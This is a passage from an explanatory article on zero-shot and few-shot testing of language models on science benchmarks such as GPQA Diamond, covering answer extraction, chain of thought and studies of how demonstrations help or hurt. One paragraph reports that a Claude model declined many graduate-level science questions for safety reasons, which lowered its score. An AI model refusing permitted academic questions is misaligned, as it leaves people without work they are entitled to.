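# Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Evaluation of Language Models on Scientific Questions

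## Zero-shot and few-shot tests of scientific knowledge

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. To measure how well a model answers scientific questions, testers give it questions with known answers and report the share it gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a grading procedure. The prompt is the text that testers send to the model. In a zero-shot evaluation, the prompt contains only instructions and the question. A few-shot evaluation adds a small number of solved questions of the same kind, called demonstrations or examples. Each one counts as a shot, so a 5-shot test has five.

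Zero-shot and few-shot tests can give the same model different scores on the same questions, so anyone comparing published results needs to know which method produced each score. The choice matters more in science because few-shot prompts need solved examples, which may not exist yet in new research.

Demonstrations do not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Any adaptation happens while the model processes the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They distinguished it from fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on solved examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands.

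### One question as two prompts

Here is a short chemistry question, made up for illustration, first as a zero-shot prompt and then as a 3-shot prompt.

| Part | Zero-shot prompt | 3-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer this chemistry question. | Answer the last chemistry question. Three solved questions come first. |
| Demonstrations | none | 1. Which compound dissolves least in water? (A) methanol (B) hexane (C) acetone (D) acetic acid. Answer: B. 2. Which compound dissolves most in water? (A) glucose (B) cholesterol (C) anthracene (D) octane. Answer: A. 3. Which compound dissolves most in water? (A) toluene (B) cyclohexane (C) benzene (D) urea. Answer: D. |
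| Question | Which compound dissolves least in water at 25 °C? (A) phenol (B) aniline (C) naphthalene (D) benzoic acid | the same |
| Answer format | End with a line that has the word "Answer:" and one letter. | the same |

The right answer is C. Phenol, aniline and benzoic acid each have a polar group that bonds with water, while naphthalene has none, and only about 30 milligrams of it dissolve in a litre of water. The three demonstrations in the table give only the answer letter. A worked example would also include the reasoning, such as the fact that hexane has no polar group.

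Vals AI, a company that tests models, shows a zero-shot and a 5-shot prompt on its *GPQA Diamond* results page. GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In both prompts, the model must choose which of four energy gaps is wide enough to tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. A state with a lifetime of 10⁻⁹ seconds has an energy uncertainty of roughly 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the option of 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is wide enough. The 5-shot prompt puts five worked examples before the question, none of them about lifetimes. They cover a recessive cancer gene, a titration, the energy levels of an oscillator, a chemists' joke about chromatography, and inheritance through mitochondria. The order of the options also differs, so the correct gap is option C in the zero-shot prompt and option D in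 the 5-shot prompt.

### From the reply to a score

A model replies in free text, often several paragraphs long, so grading starts by finding the final answer in the text, a step called answer extraction. For the naphthalene question, a program searches the reply for "Answer:" followed by a letter and awards one point if the letter matches the key and none otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, and testers often repeat the whole test several times and average the results.

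Models do not always answer in the requested format, and testers differ in how they handle replies that don't. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the handbook of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a program that first looks for the requested format. If that fails, the program tries eight other patterns in turn, such as a letter in a box or a lone letter at the end. It always keeps the last match, because a model sometimes corrects itself partway through a reply.

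Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, has used a stricter rule that gives zero to any reply without "Answer:" and a letter. Under that rule, three early open models scored between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, because they lost points on format.

Two further decisions can change a score. The first is whether to remove a model's reasoning before searching for its answer. Some models write their reasoning in a separate block before the reply, and a search program could pick up the letter of an option that the reasoning goes on to reject. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* documentation describes removing this block first. The second decision is how to score refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined many of the science questions for safety reasons, and Vals AI passed those to an older Claude model, which gave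 a score of 93.18%. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the score falls to 55.56% if the refusals count as failures. Neither score is wrong, but the higher one measures the two models together.

Search patterns cannot grade open answers, because the same answer can be written in different ways. For example, "furfural" and "furan-2-carbaldehyde" name the same compound. Testers instead use a second language model as a judge. For Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, Artificial Analysis has a judge model compare each reply with the official answer. For the research problems in *FrontierScience*, an OpenAI benchmark (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), scientists wrote a ten-point scoring guide for each problem, with points for intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. A judge model applied the guide, and at least seven points counted as success.

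### Chain of thought and three kinds of model

Chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It helps most on questions that need several steps, because the model can use the steps it has already written to produce the next one. Testers get a chain of thought in different ways depending on the kind of model.

A base model has learned only to continue text. If its prompt holds the naphthalene question and nothing else, it may well go on to produce a fifth option or another exam question, since text of this kind often continues that way. Demonstrations set a pattern in which an answer comes next. Brown and colleagues did not even need GPT-3 to write out its choice on multiple-choice questions. They computed how probable the model made each option as a continuation of the prompt and took the most probable one as the answer. They averaged the probability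 over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each option, so that a long option would not lose merely by being long. For three datasets, two of them made of school science questions, they did better with a ratio:

P(option | question) ÷ P(option | "Answer:")

The division removes the advantage an option gets from being a likely phrase regardless of the question. This scoring needs no answer extraction, and the result does not vary from run to run.

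An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests paired with suitable responses, so a tester can ask it a question directly and specify the form of the answer. It will usually write a chain of thought if asked.

A reasoning model needs no such request. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to write a long chain of thought before answering. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, against 50.6% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier instruction-tuned model. This 27-point gain from a change in training is larger than most gains from rewording a prompt.

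Chain of thought also complicates the choice of demonstrations. In tests for *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, models did worse at scientific reasoning with three answer-only demonstrations than with none. The proposed explanation is that the models copied the short form and skipped the reasoning.

### How zero-shot testing became the norm

Few-shot testing became standard practice before zero-shot testing because the models of the time needed demonstrations. Brown and colleagues filled GPT-3's prompt with as many demonstrations as would fit, typically between 10 and 100, drawn at random from each task's training set. Where a benchmark had a separate development set, they tried several numbers of demonstrations on it and used the best number for the test. On WebQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 14.4% correctly with no demonstrations,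 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. On TriviaQA, its score rose only from 64.3% with none to 71.2% with many. Brown and colleagues suggested that the gain may have been larger on WebQuestions because its questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" considers one-shot and sometimes zero-shot tests the fairest comparison with people, who often do a new task from an instruction. It also calls zero-shot tests "unfairly hard" in some cases. For example, a person asked for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know which columns to include.

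The conventions that grew out of this work differed by benchmark. Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* gives the usual number of demonstrations as five for MMLU, which contains exam questions in 57 subjects, and eight for GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems. Researchers then found that scores in mathematics and reasoning rose sharply when the demonstrations included the reasoning steps. In 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima and colleagues, showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" could bring out the reasoning without any demonstrations.

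Instruction tuning spread in the same period, but testers were slow to change their methods. Lambert recalls that the evaluations for Tülu 3 in summer 2024 still mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts. By early 2025, he says, everyone had moved to zero-shot prompting for instruction-tuned models.

*simple-evals*, the small library of test code that OpenAI published to document its own scores, emphasises zero-shot prompts that give plain instructions and ask for a chain of thought. In its notes, OpenAI describes few-shot prompts, and prompts that tell the model to play an expert, as "carryovers from evaluating base models" and from models that were worse at following instructions. OpenAI also says that plain zero-shot prompts better reflect how models perform in realistic use.

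The historical part of this case is strong. GPT-3 was a base model, and its demonstrations served partly to indicate the task, which an instruction can now do. The claim about realistic use is weaker, because OpenAI presented it as a belief and offered no data on what people put in their prompts. It is plausible for someone who asks a chatbot a single chemistry question, but less so for a laboratory that already has forty measured solubilities and wants to predict another.

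OpenAI kept demonstrations in parts of its simple-evals library. The results table lists 3-shot scores for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The prompt for the judge model, which decides whether two mathematical expressions match, contains eight solved examples. Artificial Analysis later reused that prompt to grade competition mathematics, so a score on a zero-shot test could depend on a few-shot grading prompt.

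By 2026, zero-shot testing is the default for any model that can follow instructions. Artificial Analysis lists it as one of its four principles because it considers the method suited to modern chat models. Epoch AI uses zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts on GPQA Diamond and excludes base models from its tests. Lambert says few-shot prompting of instruction-tuned models is now very rare.

Few-shot tests are now used mainly in research on base models and unusual model designs. *Forward-Free Diffusion Language Models with BPTT-Free Looped Refinement* (2026), for example, studies models that repeatedly refine a whole passage instead of writing one word after another. It used the first five GPQA Diamond questions as demonstrations and the other 193 as the test. A score on 193 questions is nearly, but not strictly, comparable to a score on all 198, even apart from the effect of the demonstrations.

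### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

The word has at least three uses in the scientific literature, and they do not coincide.

In language model testing, "zero-shot" means that the prompt contains no demonstrations, regardless of what the model saw in training.

In research on how models generalise, "zero-shot" often means that the model was not trained on the task. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, used it for the ability to perform tasks without explicit training on them, and found that fine-tuning a model on many other tasks, phrased as prompts, could improve this ability considerably. Brown and colleagues had already warned in a footnote that the term could cause confusion. Some researchers called GPT-style testing "zero-shot transfer" because the weights did not change, even though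 the prompt often contained demonstrations.

A test can therefore be zero-shot in one sense but not the other. If a developer trains a model on thousands of multiple-choice chemistry questions and a tester then asks it the naphthalene question alone, the prompt has no demonstrations, but the model has been trained on the task. Conversely, a 5-shot prompt can test a kind of problem that never occurred in training.

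Biologists also use "zero-shot" to describe tests of models trained on the gene activity of millions of cells. Such a model converts each new cell into a list of numbers, its internal representation. Biologists call it zero-shot when they use those numbers directly, for instance to group cells by type, without training the model further on the new data. Training it further on cells whose types they know is called fine-tuning. The zero-shot test involves no prompt in ordinary language and no written answer. It measures how well the model's representation separates cells, and its result cannot be compared with a zero-shot score on exam questions.

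From here on, "zero-shot" means a test without demonstrations in the prompt.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond is one of the most widely used benchmarks for testing language models on science. The full GPQA set has 448 four-option questions, which experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% right, with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. People who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts themselves later recognised as flawed. The 198 Diamond questions are those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

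That rule makes the human figures an awkward baseline for Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page attaches the 65% and 34% figures to the 198 questions, but those figures describe GPQA as a whole. On the Diamond questions, the original checkers' results are high for experts and low for non-experts because the questions were selected that way. In 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates to answer the Diamond questions and reported that o1 had surpassed them, though it added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. The FrontierScience paper puts the expert baseline at 70%. A range of 65% to 70% is good enough for a rough comparison, and models passed it two years ago.

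GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out in November 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. The highest result published by Artificial Analysis is 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got about seven of the 198 questions wrong. On Vals AI's list of September 2026, the first model leads the second by a quarter of a percentage point, or half a question. Lambert and colleagues measured the variation between repeated runs of the same model on eight benchmarks and found it was largest on GPQA, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The order of the top ten models on such a list therefore means very little.

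Differences in test settings may change a model's score by as much as 10 points. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected different settings but could not identify them, because developers often don't publish the prompt and other details. The disagreement seems to have faded since. Epoch AI later found no significant difference between its own measurements and developers' figures for leading models, including GPT-5 (84.5% against 85.7%) and Grok 4 (87% against 87.5%). Each measurement had a margin of two or three points, so the comparison could detect only large exaggerations.

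Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May. The questions have also been public for three years, so some may be in training data. Artificial Analysis took GPQA Diamond out of its main index in September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs it on new models. The science portion of the Artificial Analysis index now consists of research-level physics problems and scientific workflows that a model must carry out on a computer.

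## What examples tell a model about a task

The three solved solubility questions in the prompt shown earlier establish the answer format, a single letter after "Answer:", and the possible answers, A to D. They also help identify the task by making it likely that the next question is about dissolving in water too. Worked examples would also show a method, which is to look for a polar group and pick the compound that lacks one.

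A short instruction can convey the format and the answer set as well as examples can. Whether it can also convey the task and the method depends on what the model learned in training. Researchers began testing this on the base models of 2022.

### Demonstrations with wrong answers

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, altered one part of the demonstrations at a time to see which part mattered. They used six language models, from one with 774 million parameters to GPT-3, and put 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They tested the smaller models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, some about science, and the two largest on six.

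Scores fell surprisingly little when the researchers replaced the correct answers in the demonstrations with random ones from the same answer set. The drop was no more than five percentage points for nearly every model, and averaged 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions. Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example questions with random sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the real answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the answer itself. Demonstrations that listed only questions or only answers did about as badly as no demonstrations, or worse.

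So the demonstrations helped mostly by showing the format, the range of answers and the kind of text to expect. The models had already learned the link between question and answer in training. Min and colleagues called this use of demonstrations "task location", a phrase they took from Reynolds and McDonell. They concluded that demonstrations may not supply the link if a model has not already learned it in training, which matters for new research.

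Some results differ from the averages. Random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news, and a later study found that systematically reversed labels lowered performance substantially. The experiments covered only tasks with short fixed answers, so they provide little evidence about worked examples.

Examples can help a model even without answers. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, count demonstrations as one of many ways a prompt can adapt a model, alongside instructions, assigned roles and explanations. They point to experiments by Agarwal and colleagues in which a list of problems without solutions substantially improved performance. For a common kind of task, such as a sheet of mathematics problems, the problems alone may cue the right skill. Answers are necessary only when the task is truly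 novel.

The same view explains how correct demonstrations can lower accuracy. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, argue that a model uses the whole set of demonstrations to infer the task, the type of input and the decision rule. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on film reviews, with 32 demonstrations per prompt. In some demonstrations they reversed the review, for example from "I can say" to "I can't say" that a film is wonderful, and changed the label to match. Although every demonstration was still correct, accuracy on ordinary reviews fell across all the model families, in some cases below the zero-shot score. They suggest that many negated reviews together make reversal look like part of the rule.

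### Worked examples in mathematics

Most of this evidence concerns demonstrations that give only an answer. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked examples still improve the reasoning of newer models. They ran instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), LLaMA3 (1 to 70 billion), two Gemma 2 models, Ministral-8B, and two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B. The models answered the 1,319 school word problems in the GSM8K test set and 5,000 high school competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Every prompt, with or without examples, asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

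Zero-shot prompts at first looked clearly worse on GSM8K than prompts with worked examples because of how the testing software extracted answers. OpenCompass, which Cheng and colleagues used, took the last number in a reply as the answer, as did at least one other widely used package. A model that boxes its answer may go on to mention other numbers. In one reply to a problem about walking speed, the model correctly boxed 6, but OpenCompass extracted 12. Worked examples hid the problem because they led models to end their replies in a standard form that the software could read.

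Cheng and colleagues changed the grading program to read the number in the box, and zero-shot accuracy rose above that of every few-shot prompt. At first they regraded only the zero-shot replies, but the conclusion held when they later applied the corrected grading to both sides. With eight worked examples, chosen by any of seven methods, the newer models generally did about as well as with none, or worse. Varying the number of examples occasionally raised accuracy on GSM8K by around 0.2 percentage points, or about three problems. On MATH, nearly every few-shot setting scored below zero-shot.

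They also masked parts of the worked examples to find out what had helped under the original grading, putting "xxx" in place of the text:

| Part of the example masked | Effect on GSM8K accuracy, original grading |
|---|---|
| The question | Some of the gain disappears |
| The question and the reasoning, but not the closing phrase "So the answer is ..." | More of the gain disappears, though the phrase still helps |
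| Everything | Accuracy returns to the uncorrected zero-shot level |

A model cannot learn arithmetic from a closing phrase with no reasoning before it, so at least part of the gain came from the form of the reply.

The examples may have been too easy for strong models, so Cheng and colleagues tried better ones, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model of the Qwen family. These generally worked better than the traditional examples, and Qwen2.5-72B did better on MATH with six of them than zero-shot, but most settings showed little or no gain. The researchers also corrupted the examples by replacing half of the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most settings accuracy barely fell, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with half of the words replaced.

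Examples can change which problems a model solves while hardly changing how many. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, LLaMA3.1-8B got almost the same GSM8K score with eight examples as with none, but the two runs shared only 91 errors. The model missed another 92 problems only without examples, and 91 only with them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples, but their error counts suggest that the examples did affect this model's reasoning.

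The weaker models LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the one-billion-parameter LLaMA3.2 all improved clearly with examples under the corrected grading, so formatting cannot explain their gains. The examples probably supply intermediate steps that these models have difficulty producing on their own. Newer models were trained on many worked solutions and no longer need the examples, and some may even copy a simpler style of reasoning from them.

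These tests cover only mathematics, and Cheng and colleagues make no claim beyond it. Models can train on an unusually large supply of worked solutions to school arithmetic and competition problems, but much of science has no such supply. In materials science, for example, *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) reports that 16 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one hard set of image questions from 52.17% to 73.52%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent on the same benchmark, and more examples sometimes made it worse. GPT-4o was a strong model for its time, so the rule that strong models need no examples in mathematics does not hold for every science.

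### Counting a description in demonstrations

These experiments compare prompts but provide no common unit for measuring the value of instructions and examples. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) propose one in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* They treat the model as a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior (a probability distribution over the tasks it might face) and updates it with evidence. Demonstrations are the evidence, and a task description is a prior because it makes some tasks likely and others unlikely before the learner sees any examples.

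To calculate anything, Nguyen and colleagues need a simple kind of task, and they choose linear regression. Suppose a chemist predicts a measured property of a compound from d numerical features:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + noise

The task is a list of weights, w, unknown to the learner. A demonstration is one compound with its features and its measured value. The features vary at random around zero with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. A description corresponds to a list of weights, m. If it describes the right task, each true weight is within about τ of the matching weight in m. The description's specificity is c = 1/τ², so a smaller τ means a more specific description.

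The effective sample size of a task description is the number of extra examples a learner without the description needs to reach the same average error as a learner with it. When the description certainly concerns the right task, two error formulas give its effective sample size before any demonstrations.

With the description alone, the best prediction uses the weights in m. Each of the d weights is then off by τ² on average (in squared terms), and the errors add up to:

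dτ² = d/c

Without the description, and with almost no prior knowledge, the best predictor fits the weights to t demonstrations. If every demonstration gave the same information about every weight, the error would be d/t. Because the features are random, t demonstrations cover some combinations of features poorly, and the average error is larger:

d/(t − d − 1), for t greater than d + 1

The description is worth the number t at which the two errors are equal:

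d/c = d/(t − d − 1), and therefore t = c + d + 1

In this result, c is the precision of the description, measured in demonstrations. The remaining d + 1 is the number of extra random examples needed when starting without prior information, and it grows with the number of unknown weights.

For d = 5 and τ = 0.1, the specificity c is 100, and the description is worth about 106 demonstrations. After 100 real demonstrations, it is still worth another 103. A description that specifies three of the five weights with the same precision is worth only 3.2 demonstrations at the start, because the other two weights cause nearly all of the error. After 100 demonstrations have determined those two weights, the same description is worth 44.

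### When the description may be wrong

An instruction can be out of date or meant for another task. Nguyen and colleagues capture this with a reliability p, the probability that the description concerns the right task. If it does not, the weights come from a broad baseline distribution with variance τ₀², and m has nothing to do with them. The learner's prior is then a mixture:

p × (tasks near m) + (1 − p) × (baseline tasks)

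With no demonstrations, the best predictor hedges by shrinking every weight in m by the factor p. Its expected error is:

[(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²] × d

Making the description more specific shrinks only the part with τ². The other part, (1 − p²)τ₀²d, is a floor. A learner without the description reaches that floor after very few demonstrations. When t is smaller than d, the demonstrations settle about t of the d unknowns and leave the rest at baseline, for an error of about (d − t)τ₀². Equating this with the floor gives:

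(d − t)τ₀² = (1 − p²)τ₀²d, and therefore t = p²d

This is the most that an unreliable description can be worth before any demonstrations, however specific it is, when the baseline is very broad.

In the earlier case, with d = 5 and c = 100, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the description is irrelevant. The formula then gives a ceiling of 0.81 × 5, or 4.05 demonstrations. Simulation at the baseline variance of 10 that Nguyen and colleagues use for their examples gives about 4.7, compared with about 106 for a reliable description. With no information, the expected error is 50. The reliable description cuts it to 0.05, but the doubtful one only to about 9.5. Even a predictor that was warned each time the description was wrong would have an average error of about 5, because it would have no information in one case in ten. Making the description more precise by raising c from 1 to 100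 multiplies the value of a reliable description by about eighteen, but raises that of the doubtful one only from 4.1 to 4.7.

The collapse depends partly on how the error is measured. Squared error gives heavy weight to large misses, even rare ones. On a multiple-choice test, where every wrong answer loses one point, an instruction that is wrong one time in ten would lower the score by at most about a tenth of the total marks.

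In this model, only demonstrations can show that a description is wrong. Right and wrong descriptions look the same because their weights m come from the same distribution. Without an example, the probability that the description is relevant stays at p. With one, the learner can compare the description's prediction with the measured value. For instance, the doubtful description above might predict a value of 10 for a typical compound. If the measured value is 9, the error is about the size of the noise, and Bayes' rule raises the probability that the description is relevant from 90% to about 99%. If the measured value is 5, the probability drops below 0.1%, because a relevant description would almost never be off by so much.

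Finding out that a description is wrong does not show what is right, so the doubtful description's value does not recover at once. It is still 4.6 after three demonstrations. It rises to 6.7 after five, which are enough to determine all five weights without the description, then to 18.5 after eight and 83.5 after a hundred. A vague but fully reliable description, with c of about 0.52, also starts at 4.7, so zero-shot error does not distinguish the two. After a hundred demonstrations, the reliable description's value is 0.45.

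Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an instruction should come with demonstrations if it may be wrong. This matters little for a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, because an instruction to choose one of four options is almost certainly correct. It matters more when a researcher describes a new kind of measurement to a model, because the researcher may have misunderstood the measurement.

### Language models against the ideal predictor

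The calculations so far assume an ideal Bayesian predictor. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how close real models come to one. They trained small networks from scratch on the regression task and found that the weight a network gave to a description depended on its training. Networks trained with descriptions that were wrong one time in ten multiplied the weights in m by about 0.88, even in a test where every description was right.

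A simpler task tests pretrained language models. Each prompt lists a few numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 60 and asks for the next one. A description in the prompt gives a likely value for the mean and a standard deviation for that value. An ideal predictor weights the numbers and the description by their precision. For example, if the numbers are 548 and 431 and the description puts the mean at 510 with a standard deviation of 30, the description counts as much as four numbers. The best prediction is then (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5) ÷ 6, or about 503.

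The models answered the same 200 tasks, and most models did so both with and without reasoning. The table gives the value of a highly specific description, as precise as 36 numbers, first when it is always right and then when the prompt warns that it has a 10% chance of being wrong.

| Predictor | Always right, no reasoning | Always right, with reasoning | 10% chance of being wrong, no reasoning | 10% chance of being wrong, with reasoning |
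|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | above 60 | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | above 60 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |

Without reasoning, no model got even a third of the available value from the description, although the prompt stated its precision. With reasoning, GPT-6 Sol, Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 matched the ideal predictor. Each model's value is measured against its own results without a description. The two models with values above 60 stopped improving after about 32 numbers, so no quantity of numbers brought their error down to the level they reached with the description, and their values don't indicate superhuman performance. Qwen3.5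 also came close to the ideal when measured by error alone, while gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic mistakes.

When models answered without reasoning, examples could even lead them to neglect a good description. The typical error of Opus 4.6 rose from 13.6 with one number in the prompt to 18.9 with two, while the ideal predictor's error stayed at about 9.4. In a larger run on open models, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern and attributed it to models shifting their predictions too far towards the numbers in the prompt.

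Once the warning is given, nearly all of the description's remaining value comes from noticing when the numbers contradict it. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a predictor that ignored this evidence and kept its trust in the description at 90% would get a value of only 0.3. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 did much better, but only with reasoning.

The models also needed to know what to expect if the description was wrong. The prompt in this test stated that the mean would then be a random whole number from 100 to 999. Another version gave a 50% chance of error and said only that the mean would then be unknown. GPT-6 Sol came within 2 of the ideal prediction in 10% of its replies to that version, compared with 90% when the prompt described the alternative. Most of the models kept their trust in the description at the stated level. Real instructions seldom include the chance that they are wrong,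 and even more rarely describe what would be true in that case, so these results probably overstate how well the models would handle real instructions.

In one experiment, the task was to sort messages into two folders by a hidden rule, one of 60 possible rules. A short note in ordinary words narrowed the possibilities to two. When the prompt already contained two sorted messages, adding the note helped an ideal predictor as much as 11.4 more sorted messages would have. For Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, both with reasoning, the figures were 9.9 and 9.5.

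### From linear regression to science

The formulas c + d + 1 and p²d hold for linear regression with random inputs, but the language models were tested on guessing a number. That task has only one unknown, and every example bears on it equally, so the d + 1 term disappears. The agreement between models and theory therefore supports the general idea that a description acts as a prior, but it does not test the two formulas on language models.

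In the regression model, all demonstrations share one hidden list of weights, so each brings the learner closer to the answer. The five worked examples in a GPQA Diamond prompt have no shared weights, so examples about a titration and a cancer gene do not together determine the lifetime of a quantum state, and no number of them would be worth as much as a good description. The regression model better fits the laboratory with forty measured solubilities, although the real relation between structure and solubility is not linear.

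The theory treats a description as either right or irrelevant, but a scientific description is often right about some things and wrong about others, for example when the mechanism holds but the temperature range does not. To handle this, Nguyen and colleagues note, their model would need a separate relevance for each part. Their learner also starts with only a broad prior, whereas a language model has been trained on a large part of the scientific literature and may recognize a false description without any examples, especially if the prompt includes background knowledge. A demonstration in the theory is only an input and its output, without any reasoning, so the theory cannot measure the value of showing a method in a worked example.

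## Why worked examples help some models and hurt others

In mathematics, worked examples raised the scores of weak models, but the newer instruction-tuned models that Cheng and colleagues tested gained almost nothing from them. Reasoning models often do worse with examples than without. DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model R1, that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance, and advised users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format. DeepSeek gave no figures for the loss, and its results table includes a 3-shot score for the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP.

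One possible reason is that the usual examples are too simple for a model that reasons at length by itself. Examples written by stronger models helped instruction-tuned models only a little, but they might help reasoning models more.

### Examples from a stronger model

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with solutions that R1 itself had written. The solutions came from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of problems in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles. For each test question, a search program picked the solved problems with the most similar questions and placed them in the prompt.

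The researchers tested five reasoning models on GPQA Diamond and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. Three were small Qwen3 models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The other two, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, were distilled from R1, meaning that DeepSeek had trained them to imitate R1's written solutions. All five did worse on both benchmarks when given examples, and adding more examples lowered their scores further.

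| Benchmark | Loss with one example | Loss with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 points (2 to 10 questions) | 4 to 8 points (8 to 16 questions) |
| AIME 2025 | 6 to 16 points (2 to 5 problems) | up to 35 points (about 10 problems) |

A loss of one or two points on GPQA Diamond could be chance, since repeated runs of one model vary by about that much. But chance is unlikely to explain why all five models' scores fell and then fell further.

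The most surprising drop in scores is that of the distilled models, where even the 32-billion-parameter model lost points. Some researchers have argued that a model processes the examples in its prompt much as if it were training on them for a few steps. The distilled models had already trained on R1's solutions, so by this argument a few more of the same kind should have done no harm.

### Copying the problem instead of the method

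Wang and colleagues identify two reasons worked examples can hurt performance. When an example shares much of its wording with the question, the model treats the two as the same problem and copies intermediate steps from the example. The model can also fail to pick out the useful strategy in the example, or apply it wrongly.

An AIME problem about sixteen chairs in a row illustrates the failure to transfer. Eight people sit down so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides, and the task is to count the possible sets of occupied chairs. The example in the prompt had a rule against certain adjacent pairs, and its solution listed the forbidden combinations. The same method works for the chairs, where the forbidden combinations are any three chairs in a row, such as 1 to 3 or 2 to 4. The model did not make such a list and assumed that no two people could sit next to each other. This gives 9 possible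 sets of chairs instead of the correct 2,907.

This case could also count as copying, because the model seems to have carried over the example's rule about pairs.

Wang and colleagues give weaker evidence of copying. The question asked about eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The example also used the digits 1 to 8, but asked for two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to around 18. The model then concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions both add up to 18. This conclusion is true, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a misapplied step. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must also be even, because 36 is even, so it is 0 or 22. A difference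 of 22 would need four digits that add up to 7, but the smallest possible sum is 10. The model left out this argument and the requirement that the last digit be even.

Cases like these show that such errors happen, but not how much of the lost accuracy they explain.

An example can also change which question a model answers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on its open-weight base model, describes one such case. When Yandex asked the model how old the poet Lermontov was, it answered 26 years and added his birth and death dates. When the prompt first gave Pushkin's birth year as an example, the model answered the same question with "1814", Lermontov's birth year. For living writers it still gave ages. Yandex traced the problem to training data in which answers about age followed a fixed template with dates. After training on more varied wording, the model no longer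 made this mistake on the examples that Yandex tried. Some copying may therefore come from a model's training data and need not affect every model.

### Reasoning and answering as two stages

To find out where examples do their damage, Wang and colleagues divide a reasoning model's work into two stages. The model first writes a chain of thought z for the question x, then produces the final answer y. The probability of a particular chain and answer is a product:

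p(z, y | x) = p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this chain, and the second is the probability that it gives this answer after the chain. With a set of examples D in the prompt, both factors depend on the examples:

p(z, y | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

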